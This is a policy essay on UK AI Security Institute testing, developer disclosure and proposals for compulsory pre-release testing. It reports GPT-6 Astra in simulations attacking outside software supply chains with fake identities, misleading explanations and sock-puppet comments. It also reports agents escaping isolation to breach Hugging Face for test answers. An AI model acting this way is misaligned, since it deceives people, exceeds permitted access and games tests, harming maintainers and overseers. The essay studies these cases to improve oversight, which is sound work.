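The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, instead pools two years of results on hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and human influence. The government published it partly to "strengthen transparency", according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Pooled results show how fast the best models are improving, but they are little help to someone choosing between two products. For example, the report compares two models, one of which took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, but AISI did not name them, so a bank choosing between them could not tell from the report which was harder to break.

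System cards name the model and usually appear on release day, when most people are paying attention. But outsiders can't tell whether a card's account of AISI's work includes every important finding.

Parliament can ask the government directly, but it doesn't always get an answer. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on tests or access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that AISI would publish results where possible, according to Parallel Parliament.

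The answer for Anthropic was already public. Seven weeks earlier, AISI had described its tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest model. The MP was also asking about models that had already been released, so a yes or no would not have revealed any company's launch plans. Nine months later, Narayan himself told Parliament that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. The government seems to decide case by case whether to disclose a test, and it may keep even a test's existence private when disclosure would do little obvious harm.

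### GPT-6 Astra on release day

AISI's findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in three instalments over three months, so readers can compare what the public knew at the start with what it learned later.

In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI confirmed before the release that Astra had reached that level.

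OpenAI released Astra and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The card includes a short passage on AISI's tests of whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in a software project that other people's programs depend on. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

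In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside projects. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often requested permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering result on release day. But the card's opening summary describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI also left AISI's findings out of the launch announcement, as Gooding pointed out the next day in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, on the website of the security company Socket.

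OpenAI had evidence for its claim from one of its own tests, in which the model had a very difficult hacking task and could cheat by attacking a nearby off-limits system. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked that system 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. But the passage on AISI gives no results for Sol or any other earlier model, so readers could not tell whether AISI's test also showed an improvement.

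It also doesn't give the length of AISI's test, which would have helped readers judge the results. The next passage does give the length of Apollo Research's test. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. It cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the test was so short.

### What came out later

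On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's public release, AISI published a post and a full paper on the simulations. The post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026), confirms that the testing took place before the release. For the paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each of 100 scenarios five times with Astra's cyber filters switched off. Most runs began with a summary of what the model had already tried without success.

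In a typical attack, Astra worked out which open-source project its target depended on, looked up the project's maintainer, and wrote malicious code. It then opened an account under a false identity and asked the maintainer to accept the code, often with a misleading explanation. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first. In some runs it posted comments from fake accounts to dispute an accurate security review.

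The paper's figures are worse than those in the system card:

| Measure | System card, 3 September | AISI paper, 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks under the standard instructions | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | 29% of runs reached the most severe stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code |
| Attacks under clearer instructions | 2 of 500 runs | 4 of 49 runs, in scenarios chosen because they often provoked attacks |
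| Runs in which Astra asked for permission | 81% | 82% |
| Response to the automated reply | Went ahead in 27% | Treated it as permission in 44% |
| Attack rate of earlier OpenAI models | Not given | 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0% for GPT-5.5 |

The rise from 12% to 29% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean Astra changed. AISI had made its simulation more realistic since the earlier tests, partly by giving the model that ran the simulation better tools and more chances to correct its mistakes. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. The results under clearer instructions are even harder to compare, because the later ones come from the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs of those scenarios without the extra instruction, so clear instructions still helped a lot.

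In AISI's test, Astra attempted the most serious kind of attack almost five times as often as Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had presented as less well aligned. OpenAI's and AISI's tests can both be right, since a model may leave an off-limits system alone in one setting and attack strangers' software in another. But a customer who read only the release-day documents would have had no reason to suspect that Astra behaved worse than Sol in any such way.

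Souly and colleagues caution that Astra often noticed its surroundings might be simulated, and may have behaved worse because it thought nobody could be hurt. They add that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour in the public version. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, so a model could cause real harm while believing its attack is harmless.

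Constantin (2026) published the new figure in the headline *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* on 29 September, nearly four weeks after Astra went on sale.

The third instalment, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and AISI's hardest cyber range. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, the network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in April, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to test whether a model could discover a route by itself in a network whose design had been through a security review.

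GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate were much below 75%, so this is firmer evidence than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on the easier network.

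The test was still easier for the models than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

On release day, the public knew that OpenAI considered Astra capable of attacking well-protected systems. It also had some reassuring evidence from Irregular, the testing company that had worked with AISI on token budgets. Gooding reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The result from AISI's own hardened network came 89 days later. It does not disprove Irregular's finding, because the two tests used different kinds of target, but it would have been very useful to anyone defending a company network in September.

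AISI's pause in high-risk cyber testing was still in force when Astra came out, so it may not have had the result by then, and secrecy was probably not the main reason for this delay. That explanation doesn't cover all the supply-chain figures, since some existed by 3 September. The system card should have included the comparison with Sol if AISI already had it, and could have told readers it was still to come if AISI ran it later.

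### How much do developers disclose?

OpenAI's card for Astra is long and unusually candid for the industry. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of the British parliamentarians' open letter, is the best-known case of a developer disclosing too little and doing so too late.

Google called the model experimental when it made it available in March 2025. It published a model card of only six pages three weeks later, and a fuller version in late April. Google held that full documentation should come when a model leaves the experimental stage. Critics replied that people were already using the model and that a model's risks don't depend on its label. The critics had the better argument, because Google's approach would let a company postpone its safety documents for as long as it liked by calling a popular product an experiment.

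In its reply to the parliamentarians' letter, Google said that AISI had been among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. When Gemini 3 came out that November, Google announced AISI's early access itself.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index added new questions and several companies that had never taken part before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers much more than safety, including training data and how people use the models, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company hid a dangerous result.

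The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Disclosure was worse for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

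Another way to measure disclosure is to check whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023, including one on testing by outsiders. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

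Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. That zero therefore shows that the public can't check whether these companies kept their promise, not that they broke it. For a voluntary promise, this is nearly as bad, because nobody else is responsible for checking.

All these studies measure what developers publish, and none measures what share of AISI's findings reaches the public. Calculating that share would require knowing how much AISI found in total.

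### What METR learned from withheld examples

Readers usually assume that the missing parts of a redacted document would not change its overall message. METR had an unusual chance to check this when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

METR published its conclusions on 20 October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

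METR had also seen examples that are not in the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one review of one section, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding each example. But the omissions made the company look better than it was, and no outsider could have known this from the public text. METR's readers would have been misled too if it had not been free to mention the effect of the withheld examples.

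### The case for secrecy

Institutes and developers have four main reasons to keep findings private, and some are much stronger than others.

The first reason for withholding findings is that details can be dangerous. OpenAI's experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system and write working attacks on them. OpenAI told the makers but has not published the products' names or the details of the attacks, because users may still be running unpatched versions. This is reasonable, but security researchers have long treated such secrets as temporary. Google's bug-hunting team normally gives a software maker 90 days before it publishes. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far this system could work for weaknesses in AI safeguards.

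Disclosure probably can't work exactly as it does for software bugs. A software maker can usually fix a particular bug for good, but a jailbreak may keep working on other companies' models long after one company has blocked it. Even a test score alone can help an attacker a little. If AISI had named the two models in its jailbreak comparison, criminals would have known which one to try first. AISI could have avoided most of that risk by waiting to name them until the weaker model had better safeguards or had gone out of use.

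Institutes also need to keep test questions out of future models' training data. Souly and colleagues printed five of their 100 scenarios in full, which is a sensible compromise. Readers can judge from these whether the tests were fair, and the other 95 would still be new to a model that had memorised all five.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for silence before a launch, because a competitor could learn a lot from the news that AISI had just received a new model, but it is a much weaker reason afterwards. Companies also sometimes choose to disclose secrets. OpenAI normally hides its models' raw reasoning from customers, yet AISI's paper includes extracts from Astra's raw reasoning.

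For national security reasons, the UK should not publish a list of hospitals whose networks a particular model could break into, and some biological tests are too sensitive to describe at all. It is harder to defend withholding general rules, such as the White House's framework for testing models, whose secrecy Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks discussed in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). Publication can also improve security, because a warning is much more persuasive when the evidence for it is public. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after AISI released its Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

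The fourth reason, keeping developers' goodwill, matters most in practice in Britain. A company that expects embarrassing headlines may stop offering AISI its models for testing. The public would be worse off if AISI published everything it knew but could no longer test those models.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed but fairly encouraging. AISI disclosed its July incident, which involved Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, on 4 August, a week after detecting it (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic's next model did not go to AISI before release, but the US government's wish to test first could explain that as well as the disclosure could. OpenAI included AISI's criticism in its own system card. AISI then published worse figures, and two months later it reported on a newer OpenAI model with the safeguards switched off,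 which it could hardly have tested without the company's help. So at least one leading developer has tolerated the repeated publication of unfavourable findings.

Relying on companies' goodwill can also distort what the public sees, even if every published result is accurate. When a company can influence which findings are published, flattering ones are likely to appear more often.

Medicine has also had a gap between what regulators know and what the public is told. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the trials that drug companies had submitted to the US regulator with those published in journals. About 94% of the published trials appeared to show that the drug worked. In the regulator's analysis of all the trials, the figure was 51%. The regulator had the full results, much as AISI now knows more about some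 models than the people who use them.

### Publishing the basic facts of every test

Medicine's main remedy was to register each trial in public before it began, so that a disappointing one could not quietly disappear. AISI could do something similar with little risk. It already writes down its methods before a model arrives, and it could keep that record private until the model's release to protect the company's plans. Soon after the release, it would publish a short entry with:

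- the model and version it tested
- the dates and the number of working days
- the kind of access it had, including whether safeguards were off
- the subjects it covered, such as hacking or biology
- when it expects to publish results, or a general reason why it can't

AISI's paper on Astra already gives most of the difficult items, including the access AISI had and the number of scenarios. OpenAI's system card shows that a developer can accept publishing the number of days of testing, as it did for Apollo. For classified work, an entry could state only that AISI also tested the model in a sensitive area.

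A register would make it easier to interpret a lack of published results from AISI. If the register showed that AISI had tested a model for 15 days, and AISI had published nothing six months later, MPs could ask why without first asking whether the test had taken place, as one MP did in January 2026. Developers might object most to entries for models that AISI had requested but not received. Those entries would be among the most useful to the public but the most likely to lose AISI some goodwill, so it might be wise to begin with completed tests.

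Developers and institutes could agree on a standard format for summarising test results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes one for chemistry and biology tests. A developer would report what each test was meant to measure, how many questions it had, how the model was set up, how well human experts did, and how the result affected the company's judgement of the risk. Under a rule like this, the Astra card would have had to give a point of comparison for AISI's 60 out of 499, and readers might have learned about Sol's lower rate on the first day.

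Neither a register nor a standard summary would have revealed what METR found, because the problem was in examples that nobody else could see. The best solution is METR's own, which is to let a reviewer read the full version and tell the public whether the missing parts make things look better or worse. AISI could do this for system cards with a single sentence under each passage about its work, confirming that the summary is fair or warning that important findings are missing. Before testing began, developers would have to agree to print that sentence.

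## Which models and uses escape pre-release testing?

Pre-release testing works best for a closed model that a cooperative company plans to launch on a known date. But a model can do harm inside the company that built it, and testers may first see an open-weight model on the day it is released. Companies also update their models faster than institutes can test them, and some developers never give the institutes a model to test.

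### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with one another and get online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. One of the models was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), "was never intended for public release". OpenAI later said this prototype was mainly responsible.

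Pre-release testing would have missed the prototype because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The harm also happened during a test, as in AISI's own incident that month, so requiring more tests would not help unless developers ran them more safely.

One of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw something wrong.

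The EU AI Act may not cover the prototype. Its duty to report serious incidents begins when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act applies to internal deployment at all. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident anyway, according to LawAI. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, so the reporting duty could still apply if Sol was on the EU market by then.

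American state law is also unclear. Pho reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the incident. In a separate commentary on the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, LawAI called it "far from clear" whether the incident met their definitions. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but these can be three months apart, so all eight weeks could have fallen between two summaries. Britain has no law on the subject, only AISI's voluntary advice on best practice.

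In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI has good reason to look cooperative, but its request is still evidence that the law has a gap.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap by making safety duties begin when a company first uses a capable model internally and by requiring reports of near misses. OpenAI would then probably have had to report what its staff saw in May, well before the agents reached Hugging Face.

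Outsiders also need enough access to find out what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. The three investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first signs in May and the agents' last week of activity inside OpenAI's network. According to The Decoder, METR, where two of the three work, wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

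Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full records could contain working attacks, so it would be safer to give them to a regulator first and publish an edited version.

### Open-weight models that testers see too late

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, assessed two leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026, both after release. On 1 May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, because it chose its tests before it saw the results and some of the tests were not public.

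Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later and published the main findings on 17 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers little protection when users can remove the safeguards.

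In a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Suppose testers discover, three weeks after a launch, that a model can reliably break into a common hospital records system. If the model is closed, the developer can add a filter for every user that day, search its logs for people who have already tried the attack, and close their accounts. If the weights are public, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it, so hospitals would have to fix their records systems before criminals attacked them. The test would have been far more useful before the launch, when the developer could still have kept the weights private.

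Defenders may get some warning if a closed model develops the ability first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in general capability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for hacking. The estimates vary with the model and the tests:

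| Tester | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
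| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months applies only to hacking. It may also be slightly too long, because AISI did not try everything that might have improved the open models' results. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse at attacking one simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier, so the range doesn't fit every model and task.

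The warning can also be shorter than average performance suggests, because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average, Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. It was therefore about five months behind in average performance but only three months behind in its best attempt.

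The EU AI Act covers part of this gap because its duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The White House's testing framework leaves out open-weight models.

A better time to test is after a developer has put the model on its own servers but before it publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK and US institutes released their joint assessment on 23 July, in time for Moonshot to act on it. According to NIST, they found that the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks. But they had no power to delay the release of the weights, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which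 tests the institutes could run.

Moonshot said it had cut hacking data for its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Doing this before release was sensible, but users need independent tests to know how well it worked. AISI's study of protein models also suggests that fine-tuning could undo some of the effect.

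A law could require a minimum period, such as the EU code's 20 working days, between a model's online launch and the release of its weights. This would delay safety researchers, hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company, and others with good reasons to want the weights. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the country. For the most capable models, I would still accept a few weeks' delay to avoid a mistake that can't be undone.

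### Updates that arrive faster than tests

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). If an institute spent 20 working days testing each model, testing all four one after another would take 16 weeks. It could overlap the tests, but would then often need staff for two Google models at once.

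Other companies also need testers. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between them in the first 22 days of September, while AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold. Developers can hand over a model weeks before its launch, so any of these models may still have been tested. But even AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks per model, which would leave little time to check the results and retest any fixes.

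Institutes can save time by skipping models that have changed very little, but it is hard to know which ones those are. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in the later stages of training. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from about 56% to 61%. The joint assessment in July therefore covers an earlier model that is probably weaker at programming, and it cannot show whether Moonshot's cuts made the new model worse at hacking.

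Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that CAISI assessed. By late October, the testing company Irregular had tested it on 13 complex cyberattack scenarios. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

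Giving a model new tools can make an earlier test misleading, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, a model that answers questions about invoices may look harmless in a chat window, but if its developer later connects it to a company's bank account, a mistake could cause a wrong payment. An institute that tested only the chat version could not have seen this happen.

Cheaper and faster versions can make an attack practical even if the model is no more capable. AISI found that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Many might fail at the same step, since DeepSeek is the weaker model, but the attacker could afford to keep trying. Moonshot offers a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two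 to three times as fast, so a six-hour attack might take only two or three hours, giving a security team less time to notice it.

Existing laws cover some of these changes, but the developer is the first to judge whether a model is substantially modified under SB 53, or similar enough to an earlier one to skip independent testing under the EU code. A developer close to a launch has a strong reason to call an update minor.

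Institutes could check that judgement by running a short set of automated tests on every major update, including new tools and cheaper versions. A large rise in the scores would trigger full testing. Developers would have to tell the institute about each update in advance and give it continuing access, so that the two sides need not renegotiate for every version. This seems feasible even at Google's pace, since AISI's light tests can take only a few days. However, these tests would miss some dangers that only human experts can find.

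### Developers that decline, and those that nobody asks

A company can decline to take part, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice, or its government can discourage it from taking part, as in the September dispute over AISI's access. There is no public list of refusals, so nobody outside government can tell how common they are.

Other developers may never receive a request. A small company's model that is good only at designing viruses might fall below the law's computing thresholds, escape AISI's attention and fall outside the White House framework.

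Businesses that adapt open-weight models create new versions that no institute has tested. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, partly because they are cheap and easy to customise, and that much of this use is hard to track. The report calls for an American alternative, so it is not a neutral account of the models' risks, but their use would be just as hard to track if they came from any other country. If an insurance company fine-tunes a model on its own claims records, the result may behave differently from the version CAISI assessed, and the insurer may not know how to test for that.

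The strongest existing rule lets the European Commission demand access to a model on the market, whether or not the company signed the Code. Institutes elsewhere can test a released model by downloading it or using it as a customer would. They need no special agreement to do this, but the tests come too late to influence the release, and testers can't switch off a closed model's filters.

To cover the rest, a government would need the power to request any model it reasonably suspects of being dangerous, whatever its size, before the developer releases it. It would also need a way to hear about such models, perhaps from cloud companies that rent out computing power or from researchers in the same field. Buyers such as hospitals and government departments could help with adapted models by asking suppliers which version an institute had tested and what had changed since, and refusing to buy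 if the supplier did not know.

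## Should pre-release testing and disclosure be compulsory?

British MPs and ministers disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. On 18 November 2026, a Commons committee listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in the country's AI rules. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the best models. The position of at least one large AI company, Microsoft, is now closer to the MPs' than to Reynolds's.

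### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last.

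The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed five weeks later. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so much of the criticism comes from the government's own side. These are the ten gaps, with the British position on each:

| Gap | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
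| Legal power to obtain models | AISI needs the developer's consent |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The developer decides what an outside checker may see |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | AISI offers voluntary advice |
| Evidence of safety before release | No British law requires any |
| Incident reporting | No general duty, though the cyber bill may create one for some companies |
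| Power to restrict or stop a release | AISI can warn a developer but can't stop it |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A developer may publish a model's weights when it likes |
| Liability and redress | Developers can often pass liability to the businesses that use their models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law, with nothing specific to AI developers |

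Access, independent checks, evidence before release and the power to stop a release all directly affect a launch, but each is of little use alone. Ministers who could stop a release but had no right to see the model would have to rely on the developer's own tests. If AISI had a right to see the model but nobody could act on its findings, the developer could launch regardless of what AISI found.

The committee praises AISI's work but says that voluntary cooperation leaves three things uncertain: whether AISI will see a new model before launch, whether companies will report incidents, and whether anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". For example, AISI might think that a model's filters would stop a casual criminal but not an organised gang, while the developer thinks the filters are good enough. At present the developer's view prevails, but the committee thinks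 that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

Independent checking came up again on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the Prime Minister. According to the transcript he published, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The committee also makes an economic case for regulation. Drawing on OECD estimates, it says that higher productivity from AI could be worth up to £38 billion of extra output a year, and argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. But nobody has shown how much of that gain depends on a testing law. The report's smaller claim that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad is easier to believe, since a law would create customers for it.

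The committee does not expect a testing law to be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a broad duty to keep their staff reasonably safe, and it applies to new machines without Parliament having to name each one. A similar duty on AI developers would cover dangers nobody had tested for, but a court would usually apply it only after someone had come to harm.

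### What ministers have said

The government does not appear to have replied formally yet. Governments usually take about two months to answer a select committee, which would put the reply in mid-January 2027.

Ministers had earlier kept the question open. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked about "additional statutory requirements". Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should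 address.

The four guardrails Burnham set out in November were close to parts of the committee's report, and Byrne told him so. The Prime Minister suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. But he presented the guardrails as the start of an international conversation and did not promise a British law.

Reynolds was much firmer a week later. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that Reynolds said a legal duty to test before release would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Few supporters of a law think it would be that easy, and they want to know whether it would reduce the risks enough to justify its drawbacks.

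Governments acting alone have already imposed related requirements. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public-facing services to pass a security assessment before launch. South Korea and the US state of California have each passed disclosure laws.

### Would Britain lose access to the best models?

Reynolds mainly worries that a developer would keep its model out of Britain to avoid the law. *The Guardian* reported that officials have a related fear that AISI would lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Both are plausible, since Britain is only about 3% of the world economy, and RUSI found that companies are wary of giving models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator.

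The evidence on launch delays is less alarming. In the GovAI research that Smith cited, the share of releases delayed or withheld was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in the UK, even though EU rules are far stricter. Privacy and competition law probably explain some of that gap, and most models still reached the EU on time. Developers may be less willing to accept strict rules in Britain because it is a smaller market, but a short, clear duty to provide a model for testing would also burden them much less than EU law as a whole.

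Byrne replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. British law already works this way for cars and toys. This approach would work fairly well for a closed model with paying British customers, because a regulator could fine the company or stop its sales. It would do very little about open-weight models released by a Chinese company with no British office. The committee accepts that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China and beyond Britain's legal reach.

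A British law would also have been of limited help in September. Only US organisations had Claude Mythos 5.1, so a duty that began when a model went on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. For a model on sale in Britain, Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to choose between a White House request and a British statute. They would probably have followed the White House request and launched late in Britain. The delay would have offered some protection by keeping an untested model from British customers, but AISI would still have been waiting to test it.

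For this reason, some who agree with the government on this point want international rules first. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China to join. An international agreement would be better than a British law alone, but ministers can pursue both, and a country that has tried compulsory testing at home can tell others how it works.

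### Trust, speed and the burden on developers that cooperate

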